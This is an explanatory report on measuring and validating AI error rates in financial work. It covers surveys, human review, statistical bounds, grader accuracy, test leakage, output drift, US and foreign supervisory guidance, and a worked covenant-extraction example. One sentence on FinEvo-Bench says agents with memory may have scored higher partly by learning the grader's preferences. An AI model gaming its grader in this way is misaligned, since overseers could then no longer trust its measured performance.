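In September 2026 Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models and presentations, published a survey of errors that got past review. Randall (2026) reports in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, while the other 38% were confident that none had.

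The headline is stronger than the survey can support, because the survey measures what people believe and counts individuals, not firms. Many of those who said yes chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so they had no particular error in mind. Randall puts them at 46% of the 62% who said yes, or about 29% of all respondents. If the 46% refers to all respondents instead, they make up about three-quarters of those who said yes.

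Macabacus' press release *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a* (2026) describes a survey of the company's 75,000 users but doesn't give the number who replied. The respondents were customers of a company that profits from worry about errors, and the most worried users may have been the most likely to reply.

Some of the other answers are more useful because people were describing their own work. According to Randall, 85% spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated material before it went to a client, and only 23% of firms had a full set of safeguards, such as approved tools and a structured review. Among analysts and associates, 43% said that AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the senior staff who review them. The people who produce the first draft, and could correct it most easily, may therefore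 check it less skeptically than the reviewers do.

A larger survey comes closer to counting real errors, since it covers errors that had been found. Workiva, which sells reporting software, questioned more than 2,000 professionals, including over 800 senior executives. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 26% of the executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board. The figure still relies on executives' own reports, and Workiva is another company with a product to sell. The survey also found that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output that appeared in annual reports without human review.

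### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Firms often respond to concerns about errors by promising human review, and the law requires some supervision. The best evidence that review works comes from BankerToolBench, where experienced bankers rated none of the files ready to send. Reviewers that strict would have stopped every file. Review also helps most with work that is quick to check and easy to correct, which includes much of what analysts ask models to do.

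The same study gives one of the best reasons to doubt human review, since some of those bankers later admitted that they had missed values typed in where formulas should have been. Human sign-off also failed to catch the invented data in the Chinese analysts' notes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and polished files probably encourage it. Few studies have directly measured how well finance professionals catch model errors, so nobody can say with confidence what share a typical reviewer catches.

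A single detection rate would also hide the main problem, which is that reviewers are worst at finding the errors that cost the most. Suppose that 4% of a model's outputs contain a recoverable error costing $100, and reviewers catch 95% of those. Another 1% contain a damaging error costing $10,000, such as a figure from the wrong fiscal year, and reviewers catch 30% of those. The reviewers catch 82% of all the errors but prevent only about a third of the expected loss, which falls from $104 to about $70 per output.

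A second model could do some of the checking, but it has the same problem with confidence. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests models on checking financial statements, using filings from 43 large American companies, with errors planted in some of the filings. Many models found the visible errors, but many also flagged clean statements. The false alarm rate ranged from zero to nearly 100%, and a model that flags almost everything doesn't help an analyst decide where to look.

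Firms can measure their own reviewers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that firms report how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, how often they change correct ones, how long they take and how often they agree. Firms can start by planting known errors in files awaiting review. If reviewers find 40 out of 50, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. The planted errors should include wrong fiscal years, missing footnotes and broken formulas, and the firm should count each kind separately.

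## Proving that an error rate is low

In the review example above, a firm could leave an answer unchecked only if the chance of error was below 1.2%. To use this rule, the firm needs evidence that the true error rate is that low, which a small test can't provide. A measured rate can also be misleading if the model answers differently on another run, the grader makes mistakes, or the model's training data included the questions.

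### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose a model answers n independent questions and gets all of them right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and it works out at

upper bound ≈ 3 / n.

If a model answers 100 questions without a mistake, this shows only that its error rate is probably below 3%. It takes 299 questions without a mistake to show a rate under 1%, and 2,995 to show a rate under 0.1%. If the model makes one mistake, the firm needs about 470 questions to show a rate under 1%, and with two mistakes it needs about 630.

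A model also has to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% gets through 299 cases without a mistake only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time.

| Test | Cases | Upper bound after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance | 25 | 11.3% |
| BankerToolBench | 100 | 3.0% |
| MBABench-2.0 | 101 | 2.9% |
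| Saturn's consumer questions | 121 | 2.4% |
| Finance Agent v2 | 927 | 0.3% |
| FinExam-10K | 10,198 | 0.03% |

The tests in which an agent builds a complete file are closest to analysts' work, but they are too small to show an error rate below 1%, even if a model made no mistakes. Making them large enough would be expensive. Tasks in BankerToolBench took bankers five hours on average, so the 299 needed would take about 1,500 hours, or $150,000 at $100 an hour. If a person can check a figure against its source in two minutes, checking the 2,995 figures needed to show an error rate below 0.1% would take about 100 hours. A firm can realistically show a very low error rate for lookups, but probably not for whole valuation models.

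The bound also assumes that the cases are independent, but 300 figures from ten filings are not. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. With 30 figures per filing and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 figures are equivalent to about 77 independent ones.

Published error bars don't always include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. According to Vals AI's *Methodology*, the company runs some tests three times, including Finance Agent v2, and calculates their error bars from the differences between runs. For Finance Agent v2, the error bar shows how much the score would move if the model answered the same 927 questions again. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is about 3 points either way for the October leader's all-pass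 score of 55.79%. For tests it runs once, Vals AI calculates the error bar from the differences between questions instead.

### Samples weighted towards hard cases

A random sample is a poor way to study rare, costly errors because it contains few of them. Suppose a model reads annual reports, 1% of which restate the previous year's figures. The model misreads 10% of the restated reports, and each misreading costs $10,000. It also makes a mistake in 0.5% of the other reports, and each of these mistakes costs $100 to fix. The expected loss is about $10.50 per report, and $10 of that comes from the restated ones.

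If the firm checks 300 reports at random, about three will be restated, and there is a 74% chance that the firm sees no costly error. If it sees none, it would estimate the loss at about 50 cents a report.

The alternative is to sort the reports into groups, sample each group separately, and weight each result by the group's share of all reports:

expected loss = Σ (share of reports × error rate × cost per error).

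For a fixed total number of checks, the estimate is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to share × cost × √(e(1 − e)), where e is the group's error rate. Here that means checking about 243 restated reports and 57 others, which reduces the standard error of the estimated loss from about $18 per report to about $2.

The firm needs a rough idea of the error rates beforehand, which a small pilot can provide. It also needs to know how common each kind of report is. Software can count restatements, but errors that nobody has thought of are harder to count, so some of the sample should still be random.

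A test made of hard cases can't give an everyday error rate unless we know how common such cases are. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one leading model had got it wrong. Nobody knows what share of ordinary requests resemble these questions, so the failure rates on them are a poor guide to how often a model fails in everyday work. The exam is more useful for showing how consistent the models are.

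### Right once and right every time

A model can succeed at least once in several tries, or it can succeed every time. If its chance of success on each try is p and the tries are independent, the two probabilities over k tries are

at least once: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
every time: pᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 90% of tries will succeed at least once in four tries 99.99% of the time, but on all four only 66% of the time. The first figure matters to a programmer who can run automatic tests on every attempt and keep one that passes. The second matters to a bank that checks the same loan covenant every quarter and acts on the answer.

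A firm can't calculate these figures from average accuracy alone, because a model may get the same questions wrong on every try.

Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. They ran 18 models on every question six times and then calculated the chance that 16 answers, four for each question in a family, would all be right. One wrong answer in a question's six runs cuts the chance that its four answers are all right to a third. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right.

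Small differences in ordinary accuracy became much larger on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on one try, and 29.4 points behind when it had to be right every time. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest choice in the cost comparison above, fell from 74.8% to 25.6%. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right, which a test with one run per question would often miss.

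Wording mattered too. When a leading model failed a family, it usually got only one question in it wrong, so a firm that tests one phrasing of a request may miss the phrasing that fails. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This weakness probably matters more for charts and scanned documents than for the text of a filing. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure.

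People are not perfectly consistent either. In the same study, individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer 16 times, but a person with the same 90.8% chance every time would get 16 right answers in a row only about 21% of the time.

### Output drift in financial tasks

Repeatability matters especially in finance because an auditor or regulator may ask a firm to reproduce a decision months later. Engineers often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero to make its output repeatable. The output can still vary, partly because servers process requests in batches and the batch size can slightly change the calculation.

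Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested at IBM whether five models gave the same output when run repeatedly. The models answered questions about three banks' 10-K filings, wrote client summaries in a fixed format, and turned questions into database queries. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical text in all 16 runs of each task, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that small models suit regulated work better.

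The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Sixteen identical outputs are compatible with a drift rate of up to 17%, by the same calculation as for errors. The measure also counts a harmless change of wording as drift, and a model that repeats the same wrong figure scores 100%. Consistency does make errors easier to reproduce and investigate.

An agent can reach the same decision through different steps each time it runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 runs on two invented tasks, sorting compliance alerts and handling faulty data records. The decision was the same in every run for 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. All three runs on a record with a negative trade price ended in a decision to quarantine it, but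 the agent also called the tool that alerts a person in only one of them.

These agreement rates depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. Khatchadourian ran some models three times and others eight, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The software also filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, which may have made some models look more consistent than they were.

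### Decisions made from a summary

Rerunning a model on the same input gives a baseline for judging the effect of other changes. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline to measure how often a summary leads to a different investment decision than the full document does. The team included academics and staff of BlackRock, J.P. Morgan Chase and State Street Investment Management.

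The study used 300 management discussions, the part of a 10-Q in which managers explain the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. All came from large American companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4 mini summarized each document in a fixed number of bullet points, which came to about 4% of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated the outlook from either the original or the summary as bearish, neutral or bullish, which roughly correspond to sell, hold or buy. Each rating was an average of three runs.

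| What the rating model read | Management discussions | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary told to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two models' summaries, checked against the original | 19.5% | 19.9% |

*Share of documents on which the rating changed, averaged over the two rating models.*

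A plain summary changed the rating more than four times as often as rereading did. *Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), a newsletter article about the study, gives higher baselines of about 11% and 9% because those figures are for Gemini alone, which was less steady than Claude. Klement describes the changes as switches between buy and sell, but the count also includes moves to and from neutral, which are less serious.

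The summaries mostly went wrong by leaving things out. Caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. When Lee and colleagues took the summaries that had changed a rating and put the missing qualifiers back, the original rating returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. A grader checking each sentence of such a summary against the filing could find nothing false in it. Any two of the four models they tried as summarizers also led to different ratings on about a quarter of the documents.

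A summary that changes a rating could also improve it by removing distractions. Lee and colleagues tested this in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. Forecasts based on plain summaries matched the next quarter's returns about an eighth less well than forecasts based on the originals, while those based on summaries checked against the source matched them 8.3% better. The first result suggests that the changes caused by plain summaries were harmful overall. The ratings came from two small, cheap models, and stronger models' ratings might change less.

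### How accurate the graders are

Most of the error rates in this field are based on marks given by a language model, which can differ from a person's. Shetty and colleagues had both GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader mark 989 essay answers, 43 from each of 23 models. The human grader's marks were on average 5.6 points higher out of 100, and the two graders gave the same mark on 70.4% of the answers.

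The gap varied between models. The person gave GPT-4.1's essays 14.1 points more than the automated grader did, but gave o4-mini's essays 3.3 points less. As a result, the automated grader ranked o4-mini first, while the person ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Adding 5.6 points to every score would therefore have made o4-mini's score less accurate. Shetty and colleagues suggest that the automated grader was harsher because it was told to be strict and the reference answers were shorter than the models' essays. Some of the disagreement may also come from the person's mistakes, since only one person graded the essays.

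Automated graders do better with narrow checks. The grader in BankerToolBench matched bankers' pass-or-fail verdicts on individual checks 88.2% of the time, compared with 84.6% agreement among the bankers themselves. Its scores also barely changed when it graded the same work again, though a consistent grader can repeat the same mistake.

Agreement of 88% is good enough to compare models that fail half their checks, but much too low to show that a model rarely fails. Let e be the true error rate, a the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The measured error rate is then

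m = e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a.

If a grader misjudges a fraction a of answers, even a perfect model has a measured error rate of a. Suppose the grader was wrong in all of the 11.8% of cases where it disagreed with bankers, and was equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers. The measured error rate would then be 11.8% for a model with no errors, 12.6% for one with a true error rate of 1%, and 13.3% for one with a true error rate of 2%. The second model makes half as many mistakes as the third, but their measured rates differ by less than one percentage point.

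### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A firm can estimate a and b by having people grade some of the same answers, and then solve the equation for the true error rate:

e = (m − a) / (1 − a − b).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. It works even if the human-graded set and the test have different proportions of right and wrong answers, provided the LLM grader misjudges each kind of answer as often in one as in the other.

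Suppose an automated grader marks 80 of 1,000 answers wrong. People graded 360 other answers and found 300 right and 60 wrong. The grader wrongly failed 15 of the right ones (5%) and wrongly passed 12 of the wrong ones (20%), so it caught 80% of the wrong answers. The corrected error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, half the measured 8%.

The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 3.9 points either way, compared with 1.7 for the raw 8%, because a and b are estimates too. The raw figure's narrower range, 6.3% to 9.7%, doesn't include the corrected estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten human-graded answers of each kind, right and wrong, and then grading more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. When the true error rate is low, the right answers contribute more, because nearly all the apparent errors are false alarms.

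Grading a sample from the test itself can be more efficient. Suppose people regrade all 80 answers that the automated grader failed and find 32 real errors. They then grade a random 300 of the 920 that passed and find three errors, which implies about nine in all 920. The estimated error rate is (32 + 9) / 1,000, or 4.1%, with a margin of about 1.5 points. This takes 380 human grades, almost the same number as before, but the estimate is much more precise because people have checked most of the errors directly.

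Neither method helps much if the target is far below the grader's own error rate. If the grader wrongly fails 11.8% of right answers, a firm using the correction formula would need people to grade about 6,700 right answers to bring the margin down to one point. Having people grade 300 answers without an automated grader would be far cheaper.

The differences in Shetty and colleagues' results suggest that one correction can't be reused for every model. When two models are nearly tied, a small leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to report whether models share a calibration set and how large that set is.

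Human grades are also imperfect. If bankers disagree on 15% of the checks, a claim that a model fails 1% of them depends heavily on which banker graded it. A firm can have two people grade each answer independently and a third settle the differences, but this costs more than twice as much as using one grader. The questions also need checking. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of the 251 families that had passed their human trial because an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or similar faults. Even a perfect model would have appeared to make mistakes if such questions had been left in.

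### Questions that the model has already seen

Leakage, also called contamination, happens when test questions or close copies end up in a model's training data. A model may then remember an answer it couldn't work out. Unlike faulty answer keys, which make a good model look worse, leakage makes error rates look lower than they are. If half the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right, a true error rate of 10% looks like 5%.

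Test makers mostly rely on secrecy or new questions. Shetty and colleagues and Patel and colleagues used mock exams behind a paywall, but a paywall doesn't stop candidates from discussing questions online. Patel and colleagues' Level I questions also came from a 2024 practice pack, and the newest model they tested came out in November 2025, so copies had plenty of time to spread.

Like Vals AI, Kelly and colleagues keep most of their questions private: they published 112 and held back 432. Even private questions are not completely secret, because a tester has to send them to the provider's servers to get answers from a commercial model. A firm that tests a model on its own documents should check that its contract forbids the provider from training on them.

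Newly written questions protect better against memorization, and variants of old ones can reveal it. If a model does much worse when a tester changes the company names or the figures, it had probably memorized the original. Kelly and colleagues found little sign of memorization in their new questions. The 12 best models' scores on the original questions and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 points.

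In finance, the easiest source of new test material is newly published documents. A filing published after a model's training data ended can't be in that data, so a test built from last month's 10-Qs is almost free of leakage. Older material is especially risky for forecasts, because the training data may include news of what later happened to the share price. Lee and colleagues' study covered quarters in 2025, and its return forecasts would look more accurate than they should if the forecasting model's training data ran past those quarters. Leakage would affect the study's comparison between originals and summaries less, since the same model made all the forecasts.

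A firm can also leak its own test by using it to choose a prompt. Suppose it tries ten prompts on the same 299 cases and keeps whichever one makes no mistakes. If all ten have a true error rate of 1% and their results are independent, each has a 5% chance of making no mistakes, and the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. The firm could then wrongly conclude that the chosen prompt's error rate is below 1%. It can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and measuring its error rate on another set that nobody has used before.

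## Testing before and after deployment

After choosing a model and estimating the cost of its errors, a firm still has to show that the system works on the firm's own documents and keeps working once staff rely on it. Banks have long had to do this for other kinds of models. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

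### What supervisors require

For 15 years the main American guidance on managing model risk was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and a footnote excludes generative AI and agents because these are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's model for forecasting defaults but not the language model that summarizes its loan files.

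The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models.

Banks are not free to use language models untested. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says these tools remain subject to general expectations on risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would formally request information on banks' use of generative AI and agents. The request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and The Daily Record (2026) notes that such a request does not create rules.

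The OCC and the Federal Reserve now cover AI in routine examinations, including whether a bank has a kill switch, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

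In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence" after an executive order. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could tighten as the consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may write down before launch what a system is for, what data it can reach and when a person must step in. The bank may then reassess the system after any material change, and monitor rare harmful events as well as average performance.

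FINRA, which regulates brokers, set out expectations for testing and monitoring generative AI in its 2026 report and discussed AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) advises firms to test their tools regularly and monitor both prompts and outputs. Chatbot output can also count as correspondence or a retail communication, which firms must review and keep. FINRA's 2027 report calls for tighter controls on AI, according to Almazora.

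Rules in other countries cover different systems. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it comes closer to covering language models than the American definition does. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would cover generative AI and agents at all financial institutions. The EU AI Act's strictest financial duties apply to systems that score individuals' credit or price their life and health insurance, but usually not to tools that value companies or read corporate loan contracts. The European Commission has proposed postponing those duties.

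None of these texts sets a maximum error rate.

| Text | What to test | Who tests | Error threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, SR 26-2 | Non-generative models, before first use and while in use | Independent experts, inside or outside the bank | Each bank sets its own |
| OCC framework for examiners | Generative AI and agents, before launch and after material changes | The bank, with independence that depends on the use | None |
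| FINRA oversight reports | Generative AI tools, with their prompts and outputs | The brokerage firm | None |
| UK principles for banks | Models, including those with qualitative output | Validators independent of the developers | Each bank sets its own |
| MAS proposal | All AI, in proportion to its risk | The financial institution | None |
| EU AI Act | Credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing for individuals | Mainly the system's provider | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider declares |

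### How a bank validates a model

Model validation is an independent check that a model is fit for its intended use. Suppose a bank builds a model that forecasts which companies will default on their loans. The developers first write down its purpose, which determines the data and tests they need. Validators then examine the design and assumptions, a step the agencies call conceptual soundness. In the next step, outcomes analysis, they compare the forecasts with what happened, for instance by counting how many companies that the model rated safe in 2023 had defaulted by 2025. After launch, the bank repeats these comparisons as its clients and markets change, and it adjusts or rebuilds the model if the results fall outside the bank's thresholds.

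The validators need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force changes. How much work they do depends on how much business relies on the model's output and what the output is used for. The agencies call this model materiality, which differs from materiality in accounting. If the need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, provided it limits the use or monitors the results more closely.

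Language models make nearly every step of validation harder. A bank that rents one from a vendor can't inspect its training data or most of its design, so it has to rely mostly on testing the model's output. The agencies recognized this problem for vendor products in general, and they accept comparison with other models when validators can't examine a model's theory.

Testing is harder when the output is open-ended. People can eventually check a default forecast against what happened, but no later event will show whether a summary left out the right things, so they have to write reference answers or rubrics. The model's purpose is also harder to define. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. A bank that validates such a bot for summarizing contracts has learned little about how well it answers tax questions.

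Vendors also replace their models every few months, and a newer version can be worse at a given task. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) tested more than 130 models on questions about long credit agreements, the contracts that set the terms of large corporate loans. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.43%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 64.69% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 63.33%. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 scored 68.42% and the later GPT-5.6 Sol 64.38%. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, but a bank that accepted each upgrade without testing it could have ended up with a worse tool. An upgrade can also cost more. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same token prices as Opus 4.6 but used 131,000 tokens per test instead of 75,000, and it scored about a point lower.

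An agent can change even if the vendor does nothing, because some agents keep notes on past work. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 tasks from 20 kinds of financial work, such as credit reviews and insurance claims. Agents that kept what they had learned scored 9 to 19 points higher than the same agents with their memory wiped before each task. Part of the gain may come from learning the grader's preferences, since the same Claude-based grader scored the work and gave the feedback. On a trading floor, the feedback would come from whoever corrected the agent, and the agent would probably remember bad corrections as well as good ones. A validation report on such an agent therefore covers only its state when it was tested.

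### How firms test in practice

The published cases come mostly from companies that sell AI tools, and most describe the company's own set of test documents. Hebbia and Model ML each compared a new model with an older or rival one on tasks resembling their customers' work. A bank needs the same kind of comparison when it replaces a model. Deng and colleagues, some of whom work for Alibaba Cloud, built their tasks from real cases at financial institutions after removing clients' identities. One expert drafted each rubric, and another tested it on all six cases it covered before anyone ran a model.

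Microsoft has published an in-house testing system that other firms can adapt. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) provides 251 questions, the rubrics, and the software that runs and grades an agent. One hundred questions concern invoices and payments in an invented company's accounting system, such as how much a customer owes on a given date. Another 126 ask about the finances of listed companies, and 25 ask for a full company profile.

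A language model grades each answer on up to eight qualities, including accuracy, citations, depth and recency. Each quality has its own list of checks, which the model scores individually from 0 to 1. Pauli and colleagues tried the checks on real answers, dropped those on which agents no longer scored differently, and rewrote the ambiguous ones. Any firm writing a rubric could test and revise its checks in the same way.

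The tests measure accuracy only on the accounting questions, where a database holds the right answer. For questions about listed companies, they check whether the sources support the answer, since a price-to-earnings ratio, for instance, depends on whether the source uses past or forecast earnings. This is reasonable, but an analyst would also want to know whether the figure is right, and a firm adapting the system could add that check by specifying the definition in the question.

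Microsoft's own agent, the Finance Agent for Microsoft 365 Copilot, scored higher on reliability than the general-purpose agents. The result deserves some caution because Microsoft built the agent, chose the questions and wrote the rubric with help from its own experts. Some checks also reflect how a particular product works. For example, an agent loses points if it gives the correct balance for an invoice without linking to the record in the accounting system. The evaluation system is more useful to a buyer than the ranking, because the buyer can replace the questions with its own.

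Firms publish much less about the two kinds of test that come closest to real use: parallel running, in which staff and the tool do the same work for a while, and regular sampling of live output. A bank has little to gain from publishing its own error rate. FrontierFinance, in which professionals and agents built the same ten financial models, resembles a small parallel run. The internal audits in Workiva's survey resemble sampling, but they found errors after the output had reached investors or the board.

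### A covenant tool from start to finish

For example, a lender could run all these tests on a tool that reads credit agreements and extracts the covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings.

CorpFin is the natural public starting point. Its main test has 858 questions from 43 agreements, many of them more than 200 pages long. Vals AI asked each question three times: with only the pages that held the answer, with about 80 pages, and with as much of the agreement as the model could take in. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.19%. Vals AI then retired the test because scores had levelled off, so a lender must test newer models itself.

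An error rate of 27% does not transfer directly to the tool, because some CorpFin questions call for opinions that the tool won't have to give, such as whether an agreement defines earnings in an unusual way. Other questions match its job exactly, such as finding the debt limit below which the borrower may make unlimited payouts and investments. The answer is 3.25 to 1.00, but a long agreement can contain several similar tables, and only one of them is right.

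The lender in this example processes 600 agreements a year and wants 20 facts, or fields, from each. Eight fields are critical, including the debt limit, the dates on which it changes and the definition of earnings. The other 12 are routine, such as the names of the lawyers.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreements amended since signing | One-third |
| Analyst's time | $100 an hour |
| Extracting the fields by hand | 3 hours per agreement |
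| Checking one field against its source | 3 minutes, or $5 |
| Loss when the lender overlooks a breach | $250,000 |
| Chance that a wrong critical field hides a breach | 1 in 50 |
| Cost of a wrong routine field | $50 |

*All of these figures are assumed, as are the volumes above and the test results below. The CorpFin scores, token counts and prices are real.*

The lender counts errors by field, because a single pass or fail for each agreement would count a misspelled lawyer's name the same as a wrong debt limit. For each field, the tool must give the value and the clause and page it came from, or answer "not found".

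Errors can be classed as harmless, recoverable or damaging. Writing "3.25x" for "3.25 to 1.00" is harmless. A wrong routine field is recoverable, and so is a wrong critical field that a reviewer corrects. A wrong critical field that the reviewer misses is damaging. A typical example is taking the debt limit from the original agreement when a later amendment changed it, which a reviewer can miss because the quoted clause is real and looks right.

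**Price of error.** A damaging error costs 1/50 × $250,000, or $5,000 on average. A recoverable one costs about $50 to put right.

**Tolerance.** The lender assumes that an analyst working by hand gets 1% of critical fields wrong, and it requires the tool and its reviewer together to do no worse. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, the tool alone can get up to 10% of critical fields wrong. A tool with a 27% error rate, as on CorpFin, would leave 2.7% wrong after review, which is above the 1% limit.

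For its test set, the lender picks 60 past agreements at random, making sure that 20 are amended and that some lack a covenant it is looking for. Two analysts independently extract all the fields, and a third settles their differences. At six and a half hours per agreement, this takes 390 hours and costs $39,000. The lender also learns how often each analyst was wrong and can use that measurement in place of the assumed 1%.

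The lender can run several models on the same 60 agreements. On CorpFin, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 71.29%, 1.9 points behind Opus 5. If nearly all the tokens were input, Muse Spark cost about 10 cents a question and Opus 5 about 67 cents. By the break-even formula, Opus 5 is worth the extra cost if a wrong field costs more than about $30 and the 1.9-point gap also exists on the lender's own documents.

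Suppose the chosen tool gets 24 of the 480 critical fields wrong (5%). It gets 16 of the 160 critical fields from amended agreements wrong (10%), and 8 of the other 320 (2.5%). It also gets 5% of the routine fields wrong.

A check costs $5 and an error in a critical field costs $5,000, so review is worthwhile when the error rate is above 0.1%. A person therefore checks every critical field. An error in a routine field costs $50, which raises the threshold to 10%, so the lender checks only a sample of those fields. If the tool reports a critical field as "not found", the reviewer has to search the agreement, because there is no clause to check.

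After a first check that catches 90% of errors, 1% of the critical fields in amended agreements are still wrong, at an expected cost of $50 a field. A second reviewer costs $5 a field, and so saves money by catching more than a tenth of the remaining errors. In other agreements, the expected cost of the remaining errors is only $12.50 a field, so the second reviewer would have to catch 40% of them to break even. That is doubtful, because two people tend to overlook the same things. The lender therefore adds a second reviewer only for amended agreements.

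In a three-month parallel run, analysts keep extracting fields by hand from all 150 new agreements without seeing the tool's output, while other staff review that output. A senior analyst settles every difference between the two sets of results and rereads a few agreements where they match, in case both contain the same mistake. Suppose that four of the 1,200 critical fields are still wrong after review. The measured error rate is 0.33%, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.8%, or just under 1% if errors within an agreement have a correlation of 0.1. The tool passes narrowly. The run costs about $15,000, mostly for reviewing and settling differences, since the analysts would have done the extraction anyway.

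**Live monitoring.** The tool now handles 50 agreements a month, containing 400 critical fields. Reviewers should correct about 18 of those fields. A fall in corrections could mean that the tool has improved or that the reviewers have grown careless. To tell these apart, the lender plants ten errors a month in the files and removes them after review. It also checks 100 routine fields, and an analyst extracts the data from two agreements without seeing the tool's answers.

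The lender goes back to manual extraction if reviewers correct 30 or more critical fields in a month. If the tool's error rate stayed the same, this would happen in about one month in 200. If the error rate doubled, the chance of it happening in a given month would be about 87%, and if the rate rose by half, about 30%. The lender also stops using the tool if reviewers miss four or more of the ten planted errors, which has about a 1% chance of happening when they normally catch 90%. If even one wrong debt limit reaches a real covenant check, the lender suspends that field until someone finds the cause.

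**Retesting when the model changes.** The contract should let the lender stay on a fixed version and require the vendor to give notice before withdrawing it. Running a new version on the 60 agreements costs about $800 at Opus 5's prices, and software can compare the answers with the key. Suppose the new version corrects ten of the old errors and makes four new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that favorable to the new one would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Somebody should read the four new errors, because reviewers have learned to look for the old ones. To catch changes the vendor doesn't announce, the lender reruns five agreements every week and compares the values, ignoring wording.

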